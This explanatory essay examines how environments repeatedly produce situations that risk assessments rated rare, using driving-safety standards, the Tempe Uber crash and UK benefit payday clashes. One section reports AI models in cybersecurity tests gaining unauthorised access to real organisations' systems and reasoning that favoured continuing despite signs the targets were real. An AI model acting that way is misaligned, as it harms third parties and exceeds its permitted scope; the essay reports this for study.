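# How deployment environments produce situations that AI designers treated as rare

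## How risk assessments decide that a situation is rare

Risk assessment is the part of safety engineering in which designers list the ways a product could cause harm, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and choose which to guard against. Nobody can design for every circumstance, so designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, like other engineers, rate some as too rare to matter. Sometimes that rating is wrong because the deployment environment, such as a road network, a clinic, an employer's payroll or a government database, keeps producing a circumstance the designers set aside.

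Here, a situation is a set of conditions in which a system has to act. A traffic signal without power is a situation for a self-driving car. A month with two paydays is a situation for a system that calculates welfare payments, even one that applies a fixed arithmetic rule without machine learning. Exposure is how often a system, or a person subject to it, encounters a given situation. The conditional failure rate is the share of those encounters in which the system fails.

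### The basic calculation

Risk is a sum over situations:

risk = sum over all situations of (exposure × conditional failure rate × severity)

Severity measures how much harm one failure does. If every failure is equally severe, we can see the effect of exposure by counting failures. Suppose a fleet makes one million trips. It fails once per million trips in ordinary situations and once per hundred trips in one rare situation.

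| Situation | Share of trips | Trips | Conditional failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 |
| Rare | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Rare, with exposure tripled | 0.3% | 3,000 | 1 in 100 | 30 |

The rare situation occurs on one trip in a thousand and accounts for ten of the eleven failures. Expected failures are proportional to exposure, so if the designers estimate the exposure at 0.1% and the true figure is 0.3%, the same vehicles running the same software should have 30 failures in that situation instead of the forecast 10. Even if engineers halved the failure rate in that situation, they should still expect 15.

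Fuller versions of the calculation divide the path to harm into more steps. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2023) multiplies four probabilities: that a triggering condition occurs, that the vehicle then behaves hazardously, that the surroundings make this behaviour dangerous, and that someone comes to harm. Adding the products for every known combination gives an upper limit on the probability of harm, because overlapping combinations count twice. The paper's example is a truck carrying plates of ice. An automated car may fail to see the ice and follow too closely, or it may see a plate fall and swerve badly. Both paths can end with ice striking the car, so an assessment that follows only one understates the risk.

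Multiplying the separate frequencies of two conditions can also make their combination look rarer than it is when the conditions tend to occur together, as fog that blinds a camera and stationary traffic ahead do. ISO 21448, a standard for vehicles that are dangerous even when they work as specified, because the specification or the sensing falls short, covers this point. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that engineers who use exposure to argue that a risk is low must allow for the dependence between the scenario and the triggering condition.

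### Where exposure enters the standards

The older and better-known road vehicle standard is ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Its procedure for rating hazards is in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), a part that ISO has since listed for revision. Engineers pair each malfunction with an operating situation and rate the pair on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Controllability runs from C0 to C3 (the people involved can hardly avoid the harm). Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) through E1 (very low probability), E2 (low) and E3 (medium) to E4 (high), according to a hazard analysis of automated buses by the US Federal Transit Administration.

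A lookup table turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent), which sets how rigorous the design work must be. Below A is "quality management", where a company's ordinary quality procedures should suffice. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that the level depends on the sum of the three class numbers when none of them is zero, so lowering exposure by one class lowers the level by one. For a hazard with S3 and C3, exposure of E4 gives level D, E3 gives C, E2 gives B and E1 gives A. For a hazard with S2 and C2, which means severe but probably survivable injuries that drivers can normally prevent, E3 gives level A and E2 gives quality management, so rating the situation's probability as "low" rather than "medium" removes the hazard from the standard's special requirements.

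Automation gives the judgement of exposure more weight. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) points out that controllability gets worse without an attentive driver to step in, which moves systems to higher levels. Once controllability is rated C3, exposure is the main factor that can still lower the level of a severe hazard.

The consultancy Kugler Maag describes two ways to choose the class, by frequency or by duration. Frequency suits a fault that matters only when some event occurs, such as an airbag that will not fire in a collision. Duration suits a fault with an immediate effect, such as headlights going out at night. In that case, the engineer estimates the percentage of operating time the vehicle spends driving in the dark. Both methods produce a class rather than a number, and *Risk Management Core* (2023) criticises the standard for deriving a safety level from the classes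 without explicitly assessing the risk.

A situation's estimated probability also depends on how finely the engineer describes it. The Federal Transit Administration's analysts warn that a highly detailed description can make that probability very low. Driving on a steep road is fairly common, but driving on a steep, icy road at night with standing passengers is rare. An analyst who divides winter driving into enough such situations can rate every one of them as rare. ISO 26262 therefore calls for situations broad enough to avoid lowering the safety level in this way.

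ISO 21448, by contrast, leaves exposure out of its first screening of hazards, according to Putze and colleagues, so engineers don't drop a hazard merely because the situation behind it seems unusual. Putze and colleagues find no rationale for the omission and want a more rigorous evaluation. Engineers do use exposure later, when they work out how much testing they need. The standard's worked example for that step treats exposure as "known from field data", but Putze and colleagues object that it can depend on the vehicle itself, for instance on how it plans its routes.

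Some methods use exposure to set the performance target directly. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) bases an automated vehicle's allowable failure rate on the tolerable risk and the mean time between appearances of pedestrians, which differs between urban roads and highways. If pedestrians appear twice as often as the engineers assumed, the allowable failure rate per encounter is half what they calculated, and they will have designed the vehicle to a target that is too lenient.

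For medical devices, the corresponding standard is ISO 14971. An annex to its 2019 edition, summarised by Outsourced Pharma (2021), treats the probability of harm as P1, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, multiplied by P2, the probability that the situation leads to harm. For software that looks for strokes on brain scans, the hazardous situation is a stroke patient whose scan the software has marked as clear. P2 is the chance that the patient is harmed before a doctor notices the error. P1 depends on how often patients move and blur the image, and on how often the software misses a stroke in a blurred image. Because P1 combines exposure and conditional failure rate, a manufacturer can report it without stating how many blurred scans it expects.

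Specialists disagree about whether to use the split in practice. In *Probability of Occurrence* (Bills and O'Leary, 2023), a discussion on a forum for regulatory professionals, O'Leary advised against ever using P1 and P2. The annex is informative and creates no requirements, and O'Leary considers it useful only for teaching. A manufacturer who takes that advice still has to judge how often the hazardous situation will arise.

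### Where the figure comes from

Test driving is the most direct source of data on how often a situation occurs. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) proposes a measurable meaning for a United Nations rule that automated lane-keeping systems must not cause "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. It defines a scenario as reasonably foreseeable if a vehicle would encounter it more often than some threshold per hour. The data came from 20 experienced drivers, who each drove the same 50 km route six times in one instrumented car, for 63 hours in all. The vehicle ahead slowed down 1,300 times (20.6 times an hour), and another vehicle cut in 297 times (4.7 times an hour).

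Common events are easy to count like this. The difficulty starts with the rare versions of them. De Gelder and Op den Camp estimated how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, using two statistical methods on the same recordings. With a threshold of once in 100 hours, the first method put the limit of foreseeable braking at 5.41 metres per second squared and the second at 3.36. The comparison is not exact, since the first method sets limits on speed and braking jointly. Still, a car ahead that brakes at 4.5 metres per second squared falls inside one limit and outside the other, and 63 hours of driving contain little evidence about what happens once in 100. (Test mileage on its own cannot establish very low rates of harm at all, for reasons of sheer distance.)

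The method also assumes that the recorded drives took place under the conditions in which the automated system will operate. A vehicle's maker declares the conditions in which its automated driving is meant to work, such as a mapped area, certain hours or certain weather. Engineers call these the operational design domain. Conditions can still change during a trip, for example from clear air to fog. Some studies also estimate exposure from historical traffic data on human-driven vehicles, according to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, which cautioned that automated vehicles may behave differently and so meet different situations.

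Developers of medical AI more often start from a validation sample, a set of past cases on which they test the software. Estimating exposure from this sample assumes that whoever assembled it kept awkward cases in the same proportion as a clinic sees them. The sample may also be too small to include a rare situation. A situation that makes up 0.1% of use has about a 37% chance of not appearing among 1,000 randomly chosen cases. A pilot, meaning a limited first deployment, avoids having to select past cases, but estimating exposure from it assumes that its locations and months resemble those of later use.

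When measurements are missing, experts estimate how often a situation occurs. VDA (2023), the German car industry association, sells a catalogue of driving situations with exposure classes that experts assigned using various data sources. They focused on cars and left out special vehicles such as motor homes and taxis. A robotaxi is used more like a taxi than a commuter's car, so its developer would have to check those classes before using them. The Federal Transit Administration's analysts were not assessing a particular bus route, and they combined national average frequencies with engineering judgement. They noted that a bus with a steep hill on its route would encounter that situation far more often than average. ISO 26262 also includes example tables. According to *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014), these can yield an exposure value that is too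 high or too low, and predicting exposure accurately is among the harder tasks in the rating procedure.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 3,000 hazard analyses that certified engineers had produced in industrial workshops. Two engineers reviewed each analysis and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, including the exposure classes, before a senior engineer settled the rest. This is good evidence that engineers' ratings are consistent but weaker evidence that they are accurate, because engineers who work from the same definitions can share a mistaken idea of how often something happens on the road. The paper also tested how well nine language models, including GPT-5.5, could assign the classes. The best score for exposure was 0.318 on a measure that counts rare classes as much as common ones, where 1 would mean perfect agreement with the engineers.

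The final calculation in a risk assessment may not show where its figures came from. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) takes exposure "for a typical vehicle" as an input that someone else has calculated. This is acceptable, but anyone who applies the criterion relies on every assumption behind that number. The number can also go out of date. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that, under ISO 21448, a change in traffic rules or environmental conditions may be a reason to reconsider an assessment that was sound at release.

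### Edge cases, tails and distribution shift

Engineers use several terms, often loosely, for situations that an assessment has missed. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention and has not yet received it. Whether a situation is rare depends on the size of the fleet. A situation that one vehicle meets once every 10,000 hours will occur about once a day in a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day.

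A corner case is a combination of normal operating conditions. Koopman, Kane and Black give the example of an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway, each of which a designer should expect. The combination is an edge case only if it is rare and affects the system in a new way. If the vehicle can handle it without special design work, it is only a corner case. An edge case does not have to look extreme, because a light haze that a human driver would barely notice can make a perception system fail.

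Koopman's later article, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), defines an edge case by its rarity in the training data rather than in the world. High-visibility vests, for example, are an edge case if the training drives avoided construction zones, however common the vests are on the street. The two definitions concern different terms in the risk formula. Missing training data tends to raise the conditional failure rate, whereas a wrong belief about how common a situation is on the street makes the exposure figure wrong. Both problems can affect the same situation.

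The tail is the many situations that each make up a very small share of use. Ten thousand situations that each occur once in a million trips will together affect about one trip in a hundred, if they do not overlap. Koopman compares the problem to learning about a lottery from a million tickets, which will probably not include the grand prize even though it exists and matters most. A tail is heavy when it contains so many rare situations that their combined risk is not negligible, and fixing them one by one then makes little difference. A storm or a holiday can also put many vehicles in the same rare situation at once.

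Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. Koopman gives the example of a vehicle trained only on sunny days that then drives in rain. In a subtler case, a model trained on dry and wet roads may treat a damp road as either. The grand prize, by contrast, is missing because the sample was too small, not because the world has changed.

Distribution shift is a broad term because it doesn't specify a cause. A hospital's new scanner, an influx of older patients, a change in how clerks code a diagnosis, and a group of traffic signals that go dark in every storm all cause it. Each appears in the data as a difference between two sets of records, so an engineer who wants to estimate how often the signals will go dark next winter has to study the storms and the power lines.

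## What makes a situation environment-generated

Traffic signals that go dark in every storm can create an environment-generated situation, which is one that designers rated as rare but that something outside the system keeps producing by an identifiable mechanism. Such a situation has to meet four conditions:

1. The situation has a cause outside the system.
2. The cause keeps operating.
3. Somebody could have observed the cause before deployment.
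4. The design used a rate for the situation that ignored the cause.

Whether a cause lies outside the system depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. An overheating camera is clearly part of a self-driving car. A person who sits in a test car to take over in emergencies could count as part of the system or part of its environment.

A cause keeps operating if it will go on producing the situation until somebody changes something. For example, if a bus stop is across the road from an apartment building, residents will cross to it every day until the city moves the stop. A film crew that covers a street with fake rubble for one afternoon is only a temporary cause.

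"Could have observed" means could have observed with the methods and records available at the time. The phrase doesn't specify whether the developer, the operator or a regulator should have been the one to observe.

Designers can use a rate without writing it down. Engineers do this when they leave pedestrians on a fast road out of the software, whereas assigning those pedestrians an exposure class makes the rate explicit. If the designers accounted for the cause and accepted the remaining risk, the fourth condition is not met, and any accident results from a risk they knowingly took.

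### Why these failures are not bad luck

After an accident in an unusual situation, a developer may argue that the odds were tiny and the company was unlucky. The four conditions support an argument against this defence:

1. A cause that keeps operating makes the situation recur at a rate that the cause largely determines.
2. Anyone who could have observed the cause could have estimated that rate before deployment.
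3. The design relied on a lower rate.
4. A failure is bad luck only if it was improbable on the best estimate available beforehand.

A failure is therefore not bad luck if an estimate that included its cause would have shown it to be likely. Suppose designers assume that a pedestrian steps out away from a crosswalk on one trip in 100,000, but a bus stop raises the rate to one in 1,000. The car fails in one in 50 such encounters. Over 50,000 trips, the designers expect 0.01 failures, or about a 1% chance of at least one. With the bus stop included, the expected number is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%.

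A situation can be environment-generated even if nobody can predict which person will step in front of which car. The argument concerns how often such encounters happen, and past observations can be a guide to that if the cause is stable enough. Insurers similarly set premiums without being able to predict whose house will burn down.

Hindsight is a more serious worry, because almost any cause looks obvious after an accident. The best protection is to ask for evidence that predates the failure, such as a traffic count, a complaint or a published study. The estimate doesn't have to be precise. If the designers in the example had put the rate at one in 3,000, a third of the true rate, they would still have forecast a 28% chance of a failure rather than 1%.

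Developers may also reply that they never relied on an estimate of how often a situation occurs, because they were only deciding which features to build first. But leaving a feature out has the same effect on the street as assuming that nobody will need it. The reply is stronger for a prototype, whose developers may know that a feature is missing and rely on another safeguard in the meantime, though that safeguard must then handle the situation as often as it actually occurs.

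One failure can't prove that the designers' estimate was wrong, since events with a 1% chance sometimes happen. In the example, a failure is about 63 times as likely with the higher rate as with the lower one, so it is strong evidence for the higher rate. Counting pedestrians near the bus stop would provide better evidence and wouldn't require waiting for an accident.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle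 Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
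| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. To predict where an object would go, the software combined the object's previous positions with a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle, the goal was usually to continue along its lane. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, explains that the software discarded the previous positions whenever the classification changed. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software had no record of her movement. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

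Correct classification would have helped only partly. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, but only from observed movement and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second, because the company was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After that, the system would brake hard only to prevent a collision, not merely to soften the impact, and only if it could do so within set limits, including a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. By then it could not prevent the collision within those limits, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an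 alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The northbound side of the road was 51 feet wide at that point, with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. The woman was walking away from a landscaped median about 71 feet wide, where X-shaped decorative brickwork looked like a path. Signs on the median prohibited crossing. The nearest crosswalks were 380 feet to the north and 2,700 feet to the south. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on and made the signs visible from both the road and the median.

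Walking straight across the northbound lanes takes about 11 seconds. Using the nearer crosswalk instead adds about 760 feet, which takes nearly three minutes at a normal pace, plus any wait at the signal. The NTSB could not determine how the woman had reached the median or where she was going, so nobody knows whether the bricks or the detour influenced her.

### Where people cross

Pedestrian deaths away from intersections are common across the United States. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) reports that 5,279 of the 7,080 pedestrians killed in 2024, or 74.6%, were not at an intersection. The share was already about 73% in 2015 and 2016, before the Tempe crash. Of the 2024 deaths with known lighting conditions, 76.5% happened after dark.

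These figures measure deaths, not exposure. They include people who were not trying to cross, such as stranded motorists and construction workers on freeways. Jackson and colleagues also note that the country has no high-quality data on how far people walk. A large share of deaths between intersections could mean that people often cross there, that crossing there is especially dangerous, or both.

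Counts of actual crossings help separate these explanations. *People cross the street where it makes sense* (Vasquez, 2026) describes a study that combined 24-hour video of 61 street segments in Milwaukee with police crash data. About one crossing in six was mid-block, defined as more than 50 feet from an intersection, and three-quarters of the segments had at least one mid-block crossing per hour. *Factors Influencing Pedestrian Decisions to Cross Mid-Block and Potential Countermeasures* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher share at 35 sites in Virginia, where 331 of 720 crossings (46%) were mid-block. The researchers chose busy places at least 300 feet from a crosswalk and gave priority to sites with a history of pedestrian crashes, so 46% is not an average for the state. But it suggests that a citywide average could be quite misleading for a particular stretch of road.

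The layout of a street affects where people cross. Mid-block crossings in Milwaukee were more common near bus stops, shops and jobs. Xie and colleagues surveyed 540 Virginia residents about hypothetical streets and found that the main reasons for crossing mid-block were shorter distance and time. Their review of earlier research found that a raised median encourages people to cross mid-block and that bus stops increase the number of people who want to cross at all.

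Transport planners already act on this. The FHWA, the federal highway agency, states in its guidance that pedestrians near public transport typically take the most direct route they can. NACTO, an association of city transport officials, recommends a safe crossing at every stop unless there is already one nearby, typically within 100 feet.

Road width has two opposing effects. Xie and colleagues' review found that people are less likely to cross mid-block when they have further to walk, which lowers exposure. But a study of 49,000 pedestrian crossings in Paris, San Francisco and Irvine, described by the American Planning Association, found more collisions at longer crossings. A developer who sees few people crossing a wide road therefore can't conclude that the risk there is low.

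### Does Tempe meet the conditions?

Uber's test routes as a whole clearly meet the first three conditions. Street layouts and destinations were outside the driving system, and they kept giving people reasons to cross between intersections. Researchers had also studied this behaviour, and by 2016 the U.S. Department of Transportation had published an analysis of more than 70,000 crossings at 20 locations, with a model that predicted from features of the surroundings whether people would use the marked crosswalk.

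Uber had its own evidence that its cars would meet jaywalkers, people who cross outside a crosswalk. The cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators trained with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers. The NTSB report says operators met jaywalkers "routinely" in one passage and "occasionally" in another. Either word is hard to reconcile with software that had no goal for jaywalkers.

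The evidence about the crash site is weaker. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists there in 24 hours, but the count included people who may only have been walking along the road, and a nearby musical event probably raised it. Records for the previous ten years listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch. A developer could have predicted that its cars would meet jaywalkers somewhere on an urban route, but had much less reason to expect them at this spot in particular.

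The fourth condition is harder to judge. The software had no specific provision for jaywalkers, but Uber trained its operators to expect them and relied on the operator to deal with them. The condition holds if the system is the software alone, but if the system includes the operator, Uber had made some provision for jaywalkers and overestimated how well it would work.

### Was it simply a software defect?

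An engineer could accept all of this and still argue that the road doesn't explain the crash, because the woman was in view of the sensors for 5.6 seconds and competent software would have stopped the car. Volvo and Uber each simulated the crash on the same road with different software. Volvo tested its factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber tested software it had revised by September 2018, which began braking more than four seconds before the original point of impact.

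The site's history also suggests that the road was not unusually dangerous for ordinary drivers. About 16,800 vehicles a day drove north along the avenue. At that rate, some 61 million would have passed in ten years, with no recorded injury to a pedestrian.

This objection is right about the conditional failure rate. The software handled the situation badly, and the median doesn't excuse that. But exposure counted too, because the same defect would have mattered far less on a route where nobody crossed on foot. The street layout helps explain why an urban test programme was likely to encounter a defect that could be fatal.

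Only one of the three defects, giving pedestrians no goal away from crosswalks, amounted to an assumption about where people walk. Discarding an object's previous positions and delaying the brakes could each have caused a crash with something other than a jaywalker. The NTSB doesn't settle how much each defect contributed. Its account of the data attributes the misclassification to the lack of provision for jaywalkers, but its analysis also calls object identification a challenging task for any automated driving system. A developer who had correctly estimated how often its cars would meet jaywalkers would have had a reason to fix the missing goal, but might well have left the other two defects in place.

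The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight contributed. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. About five months before the crash, Uber had begun testing with one operator per car instead of two. It had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, although it seldom checked the videos. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails. An analyst who places the operator outside the system would therefore count operator inattention as a second environment-generated situation. Uber's safety plan relied on such inattention being rare.

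The woman's behaviour complicates the estimate of exposure. Blood tests found methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicates impairment, and she crossed in front of an approaching car that would have had to slow down for her. That is rarer than crossing mid-block through a gap in traffic. As with the icy hill at night, each added detail makes the situation look more exceptional. But impairment also recurs. The NTSB had earlier examined 15 pedestrian crashes and found that alcohol or other drugs had impaired the pedestrian's decisions in six. A useful description would be a pedestrian away from a crosswalk who may not yield, because it covers enough cases to estimate their frequency while still being specific enough to design for.

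### Halloween, meteorites and red lights

Suppose a car's perception system fails to recognise a child in a cardboard robot costume. On 31 October, the child is wearing the costume because of Halloween, which recurs every year on a known date. If the designers estimated the rate from recordings made in spring, the situation meets all four conditions. An annual average would also mislead them, because most of the costumes appear on one evening, which is less than 0.3% of the year. If a child wears the same costume to school on an ordinary Tuesday in March, the car may fail in the same way. This is an edge case with no mechanism behind it, unless something local, such as a theatre school on the route, keeps producing costumes. Designers may still need to handle it, but they would have to find it through broader testing because they could not predict it from a calendar.

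The fourth condition should apply only when ignoring the cause makes the estimated rate wrong by enough to affect a design decision. Otherwise, a meteorite landing on a road would seem to count as environment-generated. Its cause is external, meteorites keep falling, astronomers can estimate how often, and almost no vehicle design includes them. But including them would leave the estimated exposure practically at zero. How large the error must be depends on the severity of the failure and the size of the fleet.

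Drivers who run red lights fail the test for a different reason. They are an external, persistent and well-known hazard that a competent developer includes in the assessment. If one of them hits a self-driving car whose designers made a realistic allowance for such drivers, the accident comes from a risk that the designers counted. These drivers do pass the test at an intersection where a tree hides the signal and drivers run the light ten times as often as elsewhere. A developer who applies the city average there has ignored a local cause that anybody could have seen by visiting the intersection.

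### AI models connected to real systems by mistake

Test environments can also produce such situations. In 2026 a fault in one repeatedly put AI models in contact with real computer systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was running cybersecurity exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the exercise had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left a connection open, and that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, added a fourth incident. The four incidents involved seven test runs, all in environments that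 the same partner had built.

The open connection was a cause external to the model, and it persisted. The earliest incident was in January, and neither organisation noticed the fault until July. Anthropic acknowledged that checking all routes to the internet before the tests would have helped to reveal it sooner. The fourth condition also holds. The exercises ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of released models, which was acceptable only if contact with real systems was practically impossible. According to the September assessment, before the incidents Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within its limits.

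As in Tempe, the external cause doesn't excuse what the system did. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). By September it had instead concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task and had been reckless about possible harm.

The three models that Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, although reruns suggested that stopping was partly luck. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When investigators reran parts of its test with clearer signs that the systems were real, its behaviour hardly changed until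 the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise with a similar fault and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures estimate the conditional failure rate, with exposure held constant. Anthropic is cautious about applying them to real systems, partly because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated. It also believes that none of the original incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. Isolation reduces exposure for every model, whatever its failure rate, but only while the isolation works.

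## Situations that are rare on average but routine for some people

A situation can be rare on average but common for particular people or places. This concentrated exposure occurs, for example, when only one bus route has a steep hill and the drivers on that route encounter it on every trip.

Suppose 1% of a system's users meet a situation half the times they use it, and everyone else never meets it. The average exposure is 0.5%, but each user's exposure is either 50% or zero.

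The average still gives the right number of failures. Take 100,000 people who each use the system 200 times a year, and a conditional failure rate of 2%:

| | Exposure spread evenly | Exposure concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| People who meet the situation | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Encounters per exposed person per year | 1 | 100 |
| Expected failures per year, all users | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| An exposed person's chance of at least one failure in a year | 2% | about 87% |

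The same number of failures a year could mean that each person can expect one in 50 years, if exposure is even, or that a thousand people can each expect two a year, if exposure is concentrated. A designer who looks only at the total would rate these two cases as equally risky.

A pilot is also less informative when exposure is concentrated. Fifty randomly chosen users who together use the system 10,000 times in a year would meet the situation about 50 times if exposure were even. If only 1% of users are affected, there is a 60% chance that the pilot includes none of them, in which case running it longer with the same people would not reveal the situation.

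Likewise, a few clinics may produce most of the poor images that a medical system receives, and child benefit suspensions over missing travel records may fall on a small group of families. The best-documented case concerns payday.

### How one wage packet lands in the wrong month

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main welfare payment for people of working age who are out of work or on low pay. The Department for Work and Pensions calculates it with a computer program that applies fixed rules, without machine learning. Four working single mothers challenged those rules in court. The facts below come from the High Court's judgment in *Johnson & Ors v SSWP* (2019) and the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020).

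The calculation had four steps:

1. The claimant's first assessment period began on the day she became entitled, usually the day she claimed. It lasted a month, and each later period began on the same day of the month.
2. Her employer reported every wage payment to the tax authority, HMRC, which passed the data to the department.
3. The program added up the pay reported during the period. If it received no report, it treated her earnings as nil.
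4. The program subtracted part of those earnings from her maximum award. Parents, and people with limited capability for work, could first keep a fixed sum called the work allowance, which was £192 for those who received help with housing costs. Above that, each pound of earnings reduced the award by 63p, a rate known as the taper.

Danielle Johnson worked in a school kitchen for £472 a month. Her employer paid her on the last banking day of each month. She had claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, the day before she started work, so each of her assessment periods began on the last day of a month.

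When that day was a working day, her wage arrived on the first day of a new period. When it was a weekend or a bank holiday, her employer paid her early, in the previous period, which usually contained a payday already. 31 December 2017 was a Sunday, so she received her December wage on 29 December, in the same period as her November wage, which she had received on 30 November. The next period contained no wage.

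| | One payday in each period | Two paydays, then none |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction in first period | 63% × (£472 − £192) = £176.40 | 63% × (£944 − £192) = £473.76 |
| Deduction in second period | £176.40 | £0 |
| Total deduction | £352.80 | £473.76 |

The difference is £120.96, which is 63% of the £192 work allowance. In the period without a wage, Johnson had no earnings to set the allowance against, and she could not carry it over to another month. Her cash loss was £120.96, although the judges described it as the loss of a £192 allowance.

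Her records are consistent with the arithmetic. Her maximum award was about £950, and she received about £480 for periods with two wages, about £750 for periods with one, and over £900 for periods with none.

The swings also pushed Johnson into overdraft. The department paid each award after the period had ended, so the low award arrived in a month when she had only one wage to live on. She had to pay interest and bank charges on top of the £120.96.

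### Counting paydays on the calendar

The Court of Appeal set out the calendar for 2018. The last column applies Johnson's pay of £472:

| Assessment period | Paydays | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2017 to 30 January | None | £0 |
| 31 January to 27 February | 31 January | £176.40 |
| 28 February to 30 March | 28 February, 29 March | £473.76 |
| 31 March to 29 April | None | £0 |
| 30 April to 30 May | 30 April | £176.40 |
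| 31 May to 29 June | 31 May, 29 June | £473.76 |
| 30 June to 30 July | None | £0 |
| 31 July to 30 August | 31 July | £176.40 |
| 31 August to 29 September | 31 August, 28 September | £473.76 |
| 30 September to 30 October | None | £0 |
| 31 October to 29 November | 31 October | £176.40 |
| 30 November to 30 December | 30 November | £176.40 |

Three periods had two paydays and four had none. The counts differ because the January period without a payday followed a double payday the previous December. Johnson lost one allowance for each period without a payday, or £483.84 over the year. She told the court that she was losing about £500.

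The year was not unusual. With English bank holidays included, the same rule gives four double paydays in 2019 and four in 2020. Even without bank holidays, the last day of the month falls on a weekend an average of 3.4 times a year (12 × 2/7).

Erin Barrett, a healthcare assistant at a hospital, was due to be paid on the 28th of each month, the day her assessment periods began. In 2018 the 28th fell on a weekend or bank holiday five times. In the year to August 2018, almost none of her assessment periods contained exactly one wage payment.

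Nobody established how many people had this problem, but Lady Justice Rose, who wrote the main judgment, said it might be 85,000 claimants. The department expected Universal Credit to reach about 6.5 million households once it was fully in place. If 85,000 claimants each had 3.5 double paydays a year, about 0.4% of all monthly assessments would include a double payday. This estimate is rough, partly because it mixes claimants with households. In 2018, 25% of Johnson's assessments included a double payday.

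The two dates also coincide more often than they would by chance. A payroll expert testified that the last working day of the month was by far the most common payday for monthly staff. A solicitor from the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that represented three of the women, said many people claim benefits near the end of a month because jobs and contracts often end then. An analyst who assumed that claim dates were spread evenly over the month would have underestimated the number of clashes.

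### What the department had assumed

The double payday results from bank closing days and employers' payroll habits, which are outside the program and persist. Anyone could have predicted the dates. Rose noted that even Easter can be calculated decades ahead.

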